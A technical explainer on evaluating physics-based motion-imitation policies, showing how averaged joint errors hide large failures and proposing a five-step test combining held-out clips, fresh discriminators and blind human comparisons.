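The logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 rad, and training increased the size of the lift at every check. But the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1.03 rad). The robot had learned to keep both feet on the ground, which also kept it from falling.

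The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that one joint misses by e* for a fraction ρ of the motion, and that every other error is at most ε. With J joints, the average error is at most

ρ e* / J + ε

Bora's robot had ten tracked joints, and the hip error lasted for about 30% of the motion, so an error of 1.03 rad adds only about 0.03 rad to the average. If the other errors were zero, the hip error could reach 8.3 rad, more than a full turn, before the average reached the limit of 0.25 rad.

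Average pose error in metres can also hide a large but brief error in one joint. If one hand of a character with 15 joints is half a metre out of place for a fifth of a clip, the average rises by only 7 mm. That is less than the 12 mm difference between AMP and motion tracking on the walking clip.

Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that the motion uses, and also a physical outcome. For the leg lift, the raised foot had to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum fraction of the swing and reach a minimum height. The evidence comes from one author and one continuous line of training, but the formula holds for any average over joints and time.

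### A test of the finished policy

No single measure covers all of these faults, so a convincing test has to combine several. It would involve five steps:

1. Before training, set aside whole reference clips, with at least one example of every behaviour. Random frames are no substitute, because their neighbours in the training data are almost identical.
2. Run several independently trained policies without exploration noise, start their episodes at different points in the movement, and record positions, forces and contacts at every physics step.
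3. Calculate coverage in both directions, jerk and foot slip for the policies and for the clips set aside, and add pose error where the intended clip is known. Report the worst joint, clip and run as well as the averages.
4. Train new discriminators from random weights to separate the final policy's motion from the reference motion, and test them on motion that neither they nor the policy trained on.
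5. Ask people who don't know the source of each clip to compare the policy's motion with recordings, and show both on the same body from the same camera angle.

Two of Bora's findings explain the precautions in step 2. During training, a measure of foot height reached 61 to 69% of its target, but when Bora switched off the exploration noise, the policy never lifted the foot. The noise had only tipped the foot onto its toes. In another test, all the simulated robots started together, so every push arrived at the same point in their stride. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. When Bora varied the timing, stronger pushes caused more falls.

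The clips set aside for step 3 show how much natural motion varies. If their jerk differs from that of the training clips by 15%, a 10% difference in the policy's jerk is unremarkable.

The new discriminators in step 4 don't train against a changing policy, so they can train until their results stop improving. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) recommends comparing a discriminator's performance on training data and held-out data. Near-perfect results on the training data and near-chance results on the held-out data would indicate memorisation.

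Training two new discriminators is a useful check on a high style reward. One uses the original features, and the other adds foot velocities, contact forces and a longer window. If the first easily separates the policy's motions from the reference motions, the old discriminator was out of date or poorly trained. If only the second can separate them, the original features probably left out the difference.

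A discriminator's failure to separate the motions proves little, for the same reason that a high style reward proves little. Successful separation is more informative. If a discriminator correctly classifies 80% of a large held-out sample, half of it from each source, then some set of transitions is at least 60 percentage points more common in one source than in the other.

That difference may still be harmless, for example if it comes from noise in the motion capture. Training a discriminator to separate two sets of real clips shows how well it can do using only ordinary differences between recordings. Step 5 covers whether people notice any remaining difference.

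The human comparison needs many judgements to detect small differences. Suppose viewers watch a recording and a simulated motion side by side and pick the one they think is simulated. With 100 independent judgements, they need at least 59 correct answers to do significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level. If their true success rate is 55%, they will reach 59 only about a quarter of the time. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 600 judgements, and repeated answers from the same person don't count as fully independent.

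Some of the pairs should come from the moments when the original discriminator gave its highest rewards. If viewers identify those moments as simulated more often than the rest of the policy's motion, that is direct evidence that the policy exploits the discriminator.
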